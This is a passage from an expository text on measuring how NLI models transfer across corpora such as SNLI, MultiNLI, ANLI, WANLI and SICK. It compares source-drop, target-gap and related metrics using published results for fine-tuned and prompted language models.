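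The target gap also has a weakness, because it depends on the model trained on the target corpus. Part of that model's score may come from annotation artifacts that a model trained elsewhere had no chance to learn. The gap then includes the effect of those artifacts as well as any difference in skill at inference. A poor reference model shrinks the gap instead. A model trained on RTE's 2,500 pairs might do badly on RTE, and almost any model trained elsewhere would then have a small or negative gap.

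### A matrix for MultiNLI, ANLI and WANLI

Hosseini and colleagues fine-tuned three sizes of T5. The table gives accuracies for the largest, T5 XXL, which has 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

| Trained on | Tested on MultiNLI | Tested on ANLI | Tested on WANLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 92.1% | 55.4% | 65.9% |
| ANLI | 90.0% | 73.4% | 67.0% |
| WANLI | 84.6% | 60.0% | 86.5% |

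T5 XXL trained on MultiNLI scores 92.1% on MultiNLI and 55.4% on ANLI, a source drop of 36.7 points. Training on ANLI itself only raises the ANLI score to 73.4%, so the target gap is 17.9 points. The other 18.7 points are the difference between the two in-domain scores. ANLI is hard by design, since its test pairs had fooled an earlier model. About half of the source drop therefore comes from training on MultiNLI instead of ANLI, and the rest would remain even if the model had trained on ANLI.

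In the other direction, the source drop is −16.6 points, because the model trained on ANLI scores far higher on MultiNLI than on ANLI. The target gap is 2.1 points, so this model is slightly worse on MultiNLI than one trained there, which is still impressive given that ANLI has less than half as many training pairs. A reader who saw only the source drop would think that the model improves when it leaves its own corpus. Transfer between the two corpora is lopsided, since ANLI is nearly as good as MultiNLI as training data for the MultiNLI test, but MultiNLI is a poor substitute for ANLI on the ANLI test.

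The source drop is also misleading in the WANLI row. The model trained on WANLI scores 86.5% on its own test set and 84.6% on MultiNLI, a drop of only 1.9 points, but its target gap is 7.5 points. In the WANLI column, the models trained on the other two corpora both score about 20 points below the model trained on WANLI. This is surprising for the MultiNLI model, because WANLI's sentences imitate MultiNLI examples. Modeling one corpus on another evidently doesn't guarantee good transfer between them.

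Over all six transfers, the average source drop and the average target gap are both 13.5 points. As Calderon and colleagues point out, the two averages must be equal in any complete matrix, because both include every diagonal score the same number of times. The measures can differ only for individual transfers, or in their averages when some cells are missing.

Hosseini and colleagues scored the models on the validation sets of MultiNLI and ANLI. They had used the same sets to choose training settings for the models trained on those corpora, which probably raised the two diagonal scores a little. WANLI has no validation set, so they chose the settings for its models using MultiNLI's validation set, which may have raised those models' MultiNLI scores. These effects are unlikely to explain gaps of 18 or 20 points, but they could matter for a gap of 2.1 points.

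The full matrix also has a row and a column for GNLI, a dataset of about 685,000 pairs that language models generated for the study. T5 XXL trained on GNLI scored 91.8% on MultiNLI, 0.3 points below the model trained on MultiNLI. This result is weaker evidence of transfer than it seems, because the language model that wrote GNLI's hypotheses and labels had been tuned on MultiNLI.

In the GNLI column, the model trained on MultiNLI scored higher than the one trained on GNLI, 83.3% to 82.7%. With 490 test pairs, a difference this small could easily be chance. The diagonal cell is also not quite an in-domain score, because three of the researchers labeled the test pairs while the language model labeled the training pairs. The language model's labels matched the researchers' majority label on only 80.4% of the test pairs.

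### The same matrix for smaller models

The next table gives both measures for T5 small (60 million parameters), T5 large (770 million) and T5 XXL, in percentage points.

| Training corpus → test corpus | Source drop: small | Large | XXL | Target gap: small | Large | XXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI → ANLI | 52.0 | 50.6 | 36.7 | 17.0 | 23.4 | 17.9 |
| MultiNLI → WANLI | 26.9 | 27.3 | 26.2 | 16.1 | 28.5 | 20.5 |
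| ANLI → MultiNLI | −22.0 | −23.3 | −16.6 | 13.0 | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| ANLI → WANLI | −4.4 | −0.1 | 6.3 | 19.9 | 28.4 | 19.4 |
| WANLI → MultiNLI | 12.2 | 11.0 | 1.9 | 23.0 | 9.7 | 7.5 |
| WANLI → ANLI | 36.2 | 44.1 | 26.5 | 11.9 | 15.6 | 13.4 |

Whether larger models transfer better from MultiNLI to ANLI depends on the measure. Between T5 small and T5 XXL, the source drop shrinks by 15 points, but the target gap barely changes. This is because T5 XXL scores about 25 points higher on ANLI than T5 small, whichever of the two corpora they were trained on. The larger model is better at hard examples, but training on MultiNLI instead of ANLI lowers its ANLI accuracy by about as much as it does for T5 small. The target gap comparison is a little unfair to T5 XXL, because T5 small scores 31.3% on ANLI when trained on MultiNLI, no better than guessing, and only 48.3% when trained on ANLI, so its gap could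 hardly have been bigger.

On the MultiNLI test, by contrast, the target gaps shrink a lot as models get larger. Some of this is a ceiling effect, because there is less room for a gap when the best score is 92% than when it is 83%. The "transfer ratio" of Glorot and colleagues allows for the ceiling by dividing error rates instead of subtracting them. On MultiNLI, T5 small makes 1.8 times as many errors after training on ANLI as after training on MultiNLI, and T5 XXL makes 1.3 times as many. For models trained on WANLI, the ratio falls only from 2.4 to just under 2. Transfer from ANLI therefore improves with size on either measure, but much of WANLI's improvement appears only when the gap is measured in percentage points.

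The ratio can also change which of two transfers looks worse. T5 XXL trained on WANLI has a larger target gap on ANLI (13.4 points) than on MultiNLI (7.5 points), but it makes 1.5 times as many errors as the reference model on ANLI and nearly twice as many on MultiNLI.

One diagonal score for T5 large looks odd. After training on WANLI, T5 large scores 92.1% on the WANLI test and T5 XXL only 86.5%, although T5 XXL does better on the other two tests. Hosseini and colleagues do not explain this. A single unreliable diagonal score can distort a whole row of source drops and a whole column of target gaps. Here, the odd score affects two of the six entries for T5 large in each half of the table. It also accounts for roughly two thirds of the apparent improvement from T5 large to T5 XXL in the WANLI column, where the target gaps fall from about 28 points to about 20.

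### Percentage drops and weak models

Torralba and Efros reported the loss in each row as a percentage of the home score:

percentage drop = (self − mean others) / self

For cars, the percentage drop ranged from 7% for PASCAL VOC, a standard benchmark at the time, to 73% for Caltech-101. Tommasi, Patricia and colleagues (2015), in *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias*, objected that the percentage conceals how good the classifier was to begin with. A 75% drop takes one classifier from 100 to 25 and another from 25 to about 6, and these are very different failures. They proposed a cross-dataset measure, CD, that starts from the plain difference:

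CD = 1 / (1 + exp(−(self − mean others) / 100))

CD is 0.5 when the two scores are equal and rises as the home score exceeds the other by more points. In one experiment, Tommasi and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise cows. The classifier trained on the ETH80 collection fell from 29.8 at home to an average of 2.2 elsewhere, and the one trained on the MSRCORID collection fell from about 52.6 to 9.5. The percentage drop is larger for ETH80 (93% against 82%), but CD is larger for MSRCORID (0.61 against 0.57) because that classifier lost more points.

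Both measures have spread beyond object recognition. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2019), for example, discuss them in a study of chest X-rays, *Improve Model Generalization and Robustness to Dataset Bias with Bias-regularized Learning*. But CD always ranks classifiers in the same order as the average source drop, because it only passes that number through a curve. Tommasi and colleagues describe values close to 1 as a sign of strong bias, yet the formula can't produce a value above 0.73 when scores range from 0 to 100. And because CD is based on the source drop, it also can't distinguish poor transfer from a harder test.

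Any measure that starts from the home score can make a weak model look robust, for example when the home test is difficult. In Torralba and Efros's matrix, the PASCAL VOC person classifier scored 20.7 at home and averaged 27.1 elsewhere, a percentage drop of −31%, because two of the other collections were very easy. On Caltech-101 it scored 48.3, while the classifier trained there scored 99.6. Its target gap averaged 21 points over the five other collections.

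The same thing happens in the T5 matrix. After training on ANLI, T5 XXL is 20 points more accurate than T5 small on MultiNLI and 14 points more accurate on WANLI. T5 small still appears more robust, because its percentage drop is −27% and that of T5 XXL is −7%.

A model can also look robust because it has learned almost nothing. In the table from *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, many scores are close to 50%, which suggests a two-label version of the task and a lot of guessing. The 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 scores 52.6% on SNLI and an average of 52.5% on the other seven datasets. Its percentage drop is close to zero and its CD is 0.50, the value for perfect transfer. OPT, which is the same size, scores 82.9% on SNLI and 59.0% elsewhere, which gives a percentage drop of 29% and a CD of 0.56. OLMo 2 does better on both measures, although OPT is more accurate on six of the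 seven other datasets and only 0.4 points behind on ANLI, where both score about 50%. A table of drops without the accuracies would not show this, and the target gap doesn't help here because SNLI is the only training corpus.

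## What transfer tests found for fine-tuned models

Transfer tests for NLI date back to the paper that introduced the SNLI corpus. Results up to about 2020 come from models that are now obsolete. They are good evidence of what those models had learned from their training corpora, but weak evidence about current models.

### First tests in the corpus papers

Bowman and colleagues trained an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sentence one word at a time, on SNLI. It scored 77.6% on SNLI's test set but only 46.7% on SICK's, a drop of 30.9 points. The same kind of network scored 71.3% on SICK after training on SICK alone, 24.6 points more than the network trained on SNLI. Always answering "neutral" would have scored about 57% on SICK.

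The network labelled more of SICK's neutral pairs as contradictions than as neutral. Bowman and colleagues suspected that this happened because the two corpora presented the labelling task in subtly different ways. Their next experiment fits that explanation. When they trained the SNLI network further on SICK, it reached 80.8%, which is 9.5 points better than training on SICK alone and close to the 84% agreement between SICK's annotators. Training on SNLI had evidently taught the network something useful for SICK, although its direct transfer score was worse than giving every pair the same label. A model with low transfer accuracy can therefore have learned something relevant but draw the lines between labels in the wrong places.

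Williams and colleagues tested three models in their paper on MultiNLI. CBOW adds up the vectors (lists of numbers) that represent a sentence's words, BiLSTM processes each sentence in both directions, and ESIM also compares the two sentences word by word. The first three columns of scores are for models trained on MultiNLI.

| Model | MultiNLI, matched | MultiNLI, mismatched | SNLI | SNLI, after training on SNLI |
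|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBOW | 64.8% | 64.5% | 51.5% | 80.6% |
| BiLSTM | 66.9% | 66.9% | 50.8% | 81.5% |
| ESIM | 72.3% | 72.1% | 60.7% | 86.7% |

These models lost at most 0.3 points when moved to five unseen genres, but between 11.6 and 16.1 points when moved to SNLI, even though SNLI's sentences are shorter and simpler. The target gaps were 26 points or more. SNLI was clearly a much bigger change than the other new genres, although Williams and colleagues suggested that researchers could treat it as one more genre, "captions". The small gap between matched and mismatched scores on MultiNLI is poor evidence that a model will transfer to a corpus that somebody else built, because the same workers wrote the hypotheses for both sections.

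Williams and colleagues also trained CBOW on one genre at a time. They used a 15% sample of SNLI, about 82,500 pairs, to roughly match the size of a MultiNLI genre. The model trained on this sample did worse on every MultiNLI genre than a model trained on any single MultiNLI genre, so SNLI's weakness as training data for MultiNLI was not due to a shortage of examples.

### Six models, three corpora

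At a workshop in August 2019, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis presented a more systematic study. They trained six models on SNLI, on MultiNLI and on both together, and tested them in eight combinations of training and test data, three in-domain and five measuring transfer.

BiLSTM-max and HBMP turn each sentence into a separate vector, then compare the vectors. ESIM and KIM compare the sentences word by word, and KIM also uses WordNet, a database of relations between words. The last two models use pretraining. One is ESIM with word vectors from the language model ELMo, and the other is BERT-base. In the table, "both" means SNLI and MultiNLI together, and the MultiNLI scores are for the matched validation set.

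| Training → test | BiLSTM-max | HBMP | ESIM | KIM | ESIM + ELMo | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI → SNLI | 86.1% | 86.6% | 88.0% | 88.6% | 88.6% | 90.4% |
| SNLI → MultiNLI | 55.7% | 56.3% | 59.2% | 61.7% | 64.2% | 75.5% |
| SNLI → SICK | 54.5% | 53.1% | 54.3% | 55.8% | 56.7% | 56.9% |
| MultiNLI → MultiNLI | 73.1% | 73.2% | 76.8% | 77.3% | 80.2% | 84.0% |
| MultiNLI → SNLI | 63.8% | 65.3% | 66.4% | 68.5% | 69.1% | 80.4% |
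| MultiNLI → SICK | 54.1% | 54.1% | 47.9% | 50.9% | 51.4% | 55.0% |
| Both → SNLI | 86.1% | 86.1% | 87.5% | 86.2% | 88.8% | 90.6% |
| Both → SICK | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.5% | 54.6% | 57.1% | 59.1% |

Every model lost accuracy in every transfer, by between 3.6 and 33.7 points. The average drop was 24.9 points, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis concluded that the best models of the day failed to generalise across NLI benchmarks. But three of the five transfers were tested on SICK, which raised the average, because the drop was about 30 points on SICK and about 17 between SNLI and MultiNLI.

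Between SNLI and MultiNLI, BERT lost about 9 points on average, while the other models lost about 19. On SICK it lost slightly more than the others, because it started from higher in-domain scores and ended up with nearly the same accuracy. So its average drop over all five transfers, 22.5 points, was only slightly smaller than the other models' 24 to 27.

### A verdict that depends on the measure

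Talman and Chatzikyriakidis measured the source drop, which makes MultiNLI look like much better training data than SNLI. They took the difference as a sign that training on several genres helps. But SNLI looks like the better training data for all six models when transfer is measured by the target gap.

| Model | MultiNLI → SNLI: source drop | Target gap | SNLI → MultiNLI: source drop | Target gap |
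|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM-max | 9.3 | 22.3 | 30.4 | 17.4 |
| HBMP | 7.9 | 21.3 | 30.3 | 16.9 |
| ESIM | 10.4 | 21.6 | 28.8 | 17.6 |
| KIM | 8.8 | 20.1 | 26.9 | 15.6 |
| ESIM + ELMo | 11.1 | 19.5 | 24.4 | 16.0 |
| BERT | 3.6 | 10.0 | 14.9 | 8.5 |

BERT trained on MultiNLI scored 10 points lower on SNLI than BERT trained on SNLI, though its source drop from MultiNLI to SNLI was only 3.6 points. The source drop is smaller because SNLI is an easier test for a model trained on it. BERT scores 90.4% on SNLI when trained on SNLI, but 84.0% on MultiNLI when trained on MultiNLI. Because of this 6.4-point difference, the source drop understates the loss from MultiNLI to SNLI and overstates the loss from SNLI to MultiNLI.

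The safest conclusion is that BERT transferred about equally well in both directions, and much better than the other five models. The target gaps do not prove that SNLI is the better training corpus, because SNLI has 40% more training pairs and its annotation artifacts probably account for some of the 10 points.

Two of the study's other conclusions also look weaker when we compare accuracies. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis were surprised that ESIM with ELMo, despite its pretraining, had the largest drop from MultiNLI to SNLI, 11.1 points. Yet it was the second most accurate model on that transfer. They also concluded that KIM's external knowledge did not help it generalise, but KIM beat ESIM, the most similar model without that knowledge, in all five transfers, by 0.1 to 3.0 points. These gains are small and might not recur with other seeds, but they do not show that the knowledge was useless.

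### Why SICK defeated every model

After training on SNLI, BERT scored 56.9% on SICK, which is also the share of SICK pairs labeled neutral. A program that always answered "neutral" would have done as well. Of the study's 18 SICK scores, 15 are below 56.9%.

This comparison is a little harsh. The labels in SNLI and MultiNLI are balanced, so a model trained on them could not have learned that most SICK pairs are neutral. Guessing each label equally often would have scored 33%. BERT scored higher because it used information from the sentences, but not enough to make up for the difference in label frequencies.

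Another laboratory reproduced the result. In *Reliable Evaluations for Natural Language Inference based on a Unified Cross-dataset Benchmark*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020) trained many of the same models on SNLI and tested them on half of SICK. The table compares their scores with the earlier ones and treats BiLSTM-max and InferSent, two versions of the same design, as one model.

| SNLI → SICK | Bowman and colleagues | Talman and Chatzikyriakidis | Zhang and colleagues |
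|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 46.7% | not tested | 42.0% |
| BiLSTM-max / InferSent | not tested | 54.5% | 54.0% |
| HBMP | not tested | 53.1% | 51.5% |
| ESIM | not tested | 54.3% | 57.0% |
| BERT | not tested | 56.9% | 56.4% |

The studies' results differ by no more than 5 points for any model, and by no more than half a point for BERT. BERT had no clear advantage over ESIM, in which only the word vectors were pretrained.

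The errors that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis print suggest two causes. One SICK pair describes a young child running over fallen leaves and a young child lying on a gravel road covered with dead leaves. SICK labels the pair neutral, but BERT trained on SNLI predicted "contradiction". That prediction would have been correct in SNLI, which treats both sentences as descriptions of the same photo. Other errors are failures of inference. HBMP trained on MultiNLI did not infer that a woman playing "a guitar which is electric" is playing an electric guitar. BERT trained on SNLI predicted "neutral" for the premise that no one was typing and the hypothesis that someone was. The printed errors are a small random sample, so they cannot show which cause was more common.

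Moosavi, Utama and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Generalization by Incorporating Coverage in Natural Language Inference*, proposed a further cause. They argue that neutral hypotheses in SNLI and MultiNLI mostly have little to do with the premise, whereas those in SICK often share most of its words. In one neutral SICK pair, for example, a woman takes eggs out of a bowl in the first sentence and cracks eggs into a bowl in the second. A model trained on SNLI or MultiNLI can therefore learn to recognise neutral pairs by their lack of word overlap, which fails on SICK.

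Moosavi and colleagues tried to improve transfer by giving models an extra input called coverage, which measures how similar each word of the hypothesis is to the closest word in the premise. They added it to two models, ESIM with ELMo and a question-answering model called MQAN, and trained both on MultiNLI. One of their tests was Breaking NLI, a challenge set whose hypotheses differ from SNLI premises by a single word.

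| Model | MultiNLI | SNLI | Breaking NLI | SICK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MQAN | 72.3% | 60.9% | 41.8% | 54.0% |
| MQAN + coverage | 73.8% | 65.4% | 78.7% | 54.6% |
| ESIM + ELMo | 80.0% | 68.7% | 60.2% | 51.4% |
| ESIM + ELMo + coverage | 80.4% | 70.1% | 67.5% | 52.7% |

Coverage raised MQAN's score by 37 points on Breaking NLI, where it helps a lot to find the one word without a counterpart, but by less than a point on SICK. Improvement on a challenge set evidently does not always carry over to an ordinary corpus. In-domain scores rose by only 1.5 points for MQAN and 0.3 for ESIM, so they would not have revealed the improvement.

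### Fourteen test sets for models trained on SNLI

How well a model transfers to one corpus depends on the quirks of that corpus. Zhang and colleagues tried to reduce this effect by averaging over 14 test sets, counting the two sections of MultiNLI separately. Besides SICK, SciTail and RTE, they included sets about pronouns, inserted adjectives and hypotheses with several premises. All the models were trained on SNLI. The table shows a selection of them, including two simple baselines. One is a hypothesis-only fastText model, and the other is a random forest, which combines many decision trees that use 19 hand-made features, such as the difference in length between the two sentences.

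| Model | SNLI | Average of 14 test sets | Source drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis-only | 66.9% | 45.8% | 21.1 |
| Random forest | 54.0% | 53.2% | 0.8 |
| LSTM | 72.7% | 49.0% | 23.7 |
| InferSent | 83.7% | 52.7% | 31.0 |
| DiSAN | 84.3% | 52.1% | 32.2 |
| ESIM | 87.5% | 56.0% | 31.5 |
| BERT | 90.6% | 62.2% | 28.4 |

On SNLI, three of the neural networks beat the random forest by 19 to 30 points, but they scored slightly below it on the other corpora. Much of what they had learned from half a million pairs was useful only on SNLI. BERT was the only one of the study's nine neural networks to average above 60%.

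The random forest's score dropped by only 0.8 points, but it had little room to fall. It scored only 45.7% on SICK and 45.4% on MultiNLI's matched section, and its average is close to what a constant answer would achieve. Zhang and colleagues' majority-class baseline of 47.1% is too low. On CommitmentBank, one of the smaller test sets, their baseline scored 5.9%, although 48% of the pairs are contradictions. Always giving the most common label in each set would average about 52.6%, based on their published label shares. InferSent and the random forest are within a point of that figure, DiSAN and the LSTM are below it, and BERT's lead over the baseline shrinks from 15 points to about 10.

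BERT's average combines two very different groups of results. On six of the test sets, including RTE and both sections of MultiNLI, it scored at least 10 points above the baseline of always guessing the most common label. Its score on RTE, for example, was 70.8%, against a baseline of about 50%. On the other eight, it was at most 2 points above the baseline and sometimes below it. Researchers had generated several of those eight automatically from data made for other purposes, so BERT may have failed on them more because of unusual sentences or labels than because it was bad at ordinary inference.

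The hypothesis-only model fell to 45.8%, below even the published baseline. Zhang and colleagues took this as a sign that testing on other corpora largely removes the benefit of SNLI's artifacts. This holds on average but not for MultiNLI. The hypothesis-only model trained on SNLI scored 43.7% on MultiNLI's matched section, where the most common label accounts for about 35% of the pairs. The same kind of classifier scored 53.9% there when trained on MultiNLI's own hypotheses, so roughly half of the benefit from clues in the hypothesis carried over from SNLI. Good transfer between SNLI and MultiNLI may come partly from writing habits their authors shared.

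### Less accuracy at home, more elsewhere

If artifacts hold back transfer, training a model to rely on them less should help. Zhang and colleagues tested five such "debiasing" methods on a BiLSTM trained on SNLI:

- Adversarial training penalises the network when its encoding of the hypothesis alone gives away the label.
- Weighting changes how much each training pair counts, so that the hypothesis no longer predicts the label.
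- DRiFt trains a hypothesis-only model first. The main model then learns what the first one gets wrong, and so concentrates on the pairs that clues do not settle.
- Learned-Mixin adds to DRiFt an estimate of how far to trust the hypothesis-only model on each pair. A variant, Learned-Mixin+H, stops that estimate from shrinking to zero.

| Method | SNLI | Average of 14 test sets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6% | 49.4% |
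| Adversarial training | 78.4% | 50.5% |
| Weighting | 75.4% | 49.9% |
| DRiFt | 71.3% | 52.7% |
| Learned-Mixin | 56.4% | 51.1% |
| Learned-Mixin+H | 55.0% | 51.0% |

All five methods lowered accuracy on SNLI but raised average accuracy on the other datasets, so anyone choosing a model by its SNLI score would have rejected all five. This pattern is good evidence that part of the network's SNLI accuracy came from clues that do not work on other datasets.

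The gains were small, though. DRiFt, the best method, gained 3.3 points on the other datasets but lost 8.3 on SNLI, and it only matched the corrected majority-class baseline. The smallest gain from any method, 0.5 points, could easily be noise, especially as Zhang and colleagues chose the methods' settings using other examples from the same 14 sources. Replacing the BiLSTM with BERT gained nearly 13 points on the other datasets and also raised the SNLI score. Clues in the hypothesis were probably only a small part of why these models transferred badly, unless the methods failed to remove most of them.

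### Larger models and the tests they still failed

Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, asked which of the usual tests still exposed weaknesses in newer models. They went through 177 papers from 2020 to 2022 and collected 101 pairings of a training set with a test set, covering NLI and several other language tasks. They then fine-tuned 19 models from five families (RoBERTa, DeBERTa, OPT, GPT-2 and T5), ranging from 60 million to 13 billion parameters. Most scores are averages over three seeds.

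Gupta and colleagues considered an out-of-domain test no longer useful if at least one model scored above 90% in-domain and lost no more than 3 points on the test. Fourteen pairings of training and test data met this criterion. Many were for sentiment classification, and most of the NLI pairings used single categories from challenge sets. The only qualifying pair of ordinary NLI corpora was MultiNLI to SNLI. SNLI to MultiNLI narrowly missed the criterion, with a drop of 3.3 points.

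The next table compares their results with earlier ones. The earlier scores on the hard pairs, which a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, are from DIIN.

| Test | Earlier model | Gupta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI → SNLI | 80.4% (BERT) | 90.2% (T5, 11 billion parameters) |
| SNLI → MultiNLI, matched | 75.5% (BERT) | 88.9% (T5, 3 billion parameters) |
| Hard SNLI pairs | 72.7% (DIIN) | 85.5% |
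| Hard MultiNLI pairs, matched | 64.1% (DIIN) | 88.4% |
| Breaking NLI | 60.2% (ESIM + ELMo) | 97.9% |

Transfer improved by either measure. When fine-tuned on MultiNLI and tested on SNLI, the largest T5 had a source drop of 1.3 points and a target gap of 2.0, compared with a target gap of 10.0 for BERT. T5's transfer from SNLI to MultiNLI is less impressive than it looks, because its pretraining had included labelled examples from several tasks, including MultiNLI.

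Artifacts also affected the newer models less. DIIN had scored about 13 points lower on hard pairs than on the full test sets of both SNLI and MultiNLI, while the best newer models scored 6.6 points lower on SNLI and 3.0 lower on MultiNLI. No accuracy gap opened between MultiNLI's familiar and unfamiliar genres, although Williams and colleagues had expected one once models fitted the training genres better. The best score on hard pairs from the unfamiliar genres was 88.2%, almost the same as on those from the familiar genres.

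Other transfers remained poor, including those to DNLI, an NLI corpus built from dialogue. Among models trained on SNLI, the smallest drop on DNLI was from 91.2% to 60.4%. Among those trained on MultiNLI, the smallest drop was 14.8 points, for the smallest GPT-2, which had scored only 81.7% in-domain. The test sets did not include SICK, on which every earlier model had failed, so these results don't show whether larger fine-tuned models still failed on it.

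Several challenge sets also remained hard for models trained on SNLI or MultiNLI. Gupta and colleagues report the best score on each, considering only models with at least 85% accuracy in-domain:

- On ANLI's three rounds, the best scores were 66.0%, 53.5% and 49.6%.
- On HANS, the best score was 98.9% for lexical overlap, but only 70.3% for subsequences and 71.2% for constituents, where guessing gives 50%.
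- On SNLI pairs that people had edited slightly to change the label, the best score was 82.9%.
- On a set of diagnostic examples sorted by type, the best scores ranged from 30% to 95%. The lowest was for reasoning in which the usual direction of entailment is reversed, as when "No animals are outside" entails "No dogs are outside".

Size alone does not explain which tests newer models passed. Models of many types and sizes did well on Breaking NLI, and none did well on ANLI's third round. Training data made a larger difference on parts of HANS. Gupta and colleagues trained the largest T5 on WANLI, and it scored 97.8% on the HANS subsequence cases, 27 points above the best model trained on SNLI or MultiNLI. It also scored 3 to 5 points higher on each round of ANLI.

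They concluded that the model trained on WANLI was more robust on several challenge sets, including the edited and hard SNLI pairs. The accuracies on HANS support this. For the two SNLI sets, the conclusion rests on small drops from an in-domain accuracy of only 78.3%. The model scored 76.2% on the edited pairs and 74.1% on the hard ones, 7 and 11 points below the best models trained on the older corpora. Many of those models had the advantage of training on SNLI itself, but a user who needed correct answers on such pairs would still have been better off with one of them.

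## Transfer when the model is a large language model

Researchers know which corpus a BERT model was fine-tuned on, but they usually don't know which NLI data, if any, a large language model was trained on. Developers train large language models on much of the public web, then on instructions and solved tasks, and rarely publish a full list of either. "In-domain" therefore has no clear meaning when researchers prompt such a model with NLI questions. The model may have been trained on no labelled NLI pairs, or on several NLI corpora, including the one used in the test.

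### A row without a diagonal

A prompted model has no diagonal cell in the transfer matrix, so it has no source drop. In *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) prompted Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash with three solved examples. ("OOD" means out-of-distribution, or unlike the training data.) The model scored 82.4% on SNLI and 67.1% on ANLI's third round. Neither is its source corpus, so the 15-point difference mostly reflects ANLI's greater difficulty.

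A prompted model can still have a target gap. The cleanest way to measure it is to compare the same language model's accuracy when prompted and after fine-tuning on the test corpus. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored 85.0% on SNLI when prompted and 92.5% after fine-tuning on 10,000 SNLI pairs, a target gap of 7.5 points. That gap probably has little to do with skill at inference, because fine-tuning on only 5,000 pairs gave 92.2%, and 20,000 pairs gave only 92.8%. A few thousand pairs can hardly teach a model inference, but they can teach it how SNLI's annotators distinguished the labels and which words predict each label.

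A large language model's score also depends on the prompt. In *When Informal Text Breaks NLI*, Aluguvelly (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini for a one-word answer and gave it no examples. The model scored 87.9% on SNLI and 82.6% on MultiNLI's matched section. With the prompt that Stacey and colleagues used, which included three examples with written-out reasoning, it scored 85.0% and 84.6%. Changing the prompt therefore reduced the gap between the two datasets from 5.3 points to 0.4.

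In *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026) studied this effect in five small open models. They gave each model between 0 and 15 solved examples from the corpus under test, and repeated the experiment with ten random sets of examples. The table shows the average accuracy for each model's best prompt.

| Model | Parameters | MultiNLI | SciTail |
|---|---|---|---|
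| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 80.9% | 86.4% |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 billion | 80.7% | 74.6% |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 68.9% | 87.1% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 50.4% | 61.4% |

These scores are slightly inflated, because Dikaios and colleagues apparently chose the best prompt using the same pairs they report on. The models' ranking also changes with the corpus. Llama 3.1 ranks fourth on MultiNLI and first on SciTail.

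With one example in the prompt, Phi-4-mini gave MultiNLI pairs the same label almost regardless of their content, and this continued until the prompt had more than five examples. With no example, about 14% of Llama 3.1's MultiNLI answers would have had to change for its label frequencies to match the true ones. One entailment example cut this to under 1%, while one neutral example raised it to 30%. The example mainly changed how readily the model used each label, since a single example can hardly have changed its grasp of inference. A low prompted score may therefore reflect misplaced boundaries between labels.

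### Which corpora separated models in 2024

Madaan and colleagues asked whether NLI corpora could still be used to distinguish stronger language models from weaker ones. They tested three sizes of Llama 3.1 (8, 70 and 405 billion parameters) and three Mistral models. All six were base models, pretrained but not instruction-tuned. The tests were SNLI, MultiNLI, HANS, the third round of ANLI, and αNLI, in which a model picks the more plausible of two explanations for a pair of events.

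Without examples, the models did poorly on everything except αNLI. One example helped a lot, a fourth or fifth added little, and accuracy levelled off at around ten. Larger models then clearly beat smaller ones on nearly every corpus. The exception was αNLI, where the 70-billion-parameter Llama already scored about 85%, which left the largest version little room to improve.

Models had the most room to improve on ANLI, where none exceeded 70%, while the best scores on some of the other corpora were between 80% and 90%. On MultiNLI, the room to improve may be smaller than the gap between the models' scores and 100%. Madaan and colleagues read 40 of the largest Llama's errors on that corpus, and all of them involved pairs whose labels people could reasonably dispute.

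They also trained two models from scratch, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and tested them during training. After 2 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one), the smaller model still did no better than chance on SNLI, MultiNLI or HANS. These corpora therefore distinguish well between finished models but are of little use for tracking a small model early in training.

### What fine-tuning on SNLI did elsewhere

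Stacey and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash on eleven outside test sets, before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 SNLI pairs. Three of the sources need an introduction:

- FEVER-NLI is a fact-checking dataset converted to NLI.
- INLI, from 2025, has a separate part for entailments that a text implies without stating.
- COPA-NLI, which Stacey and colleagues built themselves, has hypotheses claiming that one event is a likelier cause or effect of the premise than another. It has two labels, so guessing gives 50%.

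They called a test set "challenging" if their GPT-4o-mini baseline scored below 70% on it.

| Test set | GPT-4o-mini, prompted | GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | Gemini, prompted | Gemini, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 85.0% | 92.5% | 82.4% | 92.6% |
| ANLI, round 1 | 77.0% | 66.0% | 79.7% | 72.7% |
| ANLI, round 2 | 63.9% | 58.1% | 71.5% | 64.1% |
| ANLI, round 3 | 58.3% | 55.4% | 67.1% | 61.5% |
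| COPA-NLI | 63.6% | 56.2% | 92.3% | 75.8% |
| INLI, implied | 60.8% | 61.4% | 85.1% | 58.8% |
| WANLI | 64.9% | 60.6% | 65.4% | 62.6% |
| **Average, challenging sets** | 64.8% | 59.6% | 76.9% | 65.9% |
| MultiNLI, matched | 84.6% | 86.9% | 83.2% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | 85.1% | 87.2% | 82.5% | 88.5% |
| FEVER-NLI | 73.5% | 71.2% | 72.9% | 71.6% |
| SciTail | 84.6% | 72.6% | 72.6% | 73.4% |
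| INLI, other pairs | 87.3% | 80.2% | 84.6% | 85.1% |
| **Average, easier sets** | 83.0% | 79.6% | 79.2% | 81.4% |

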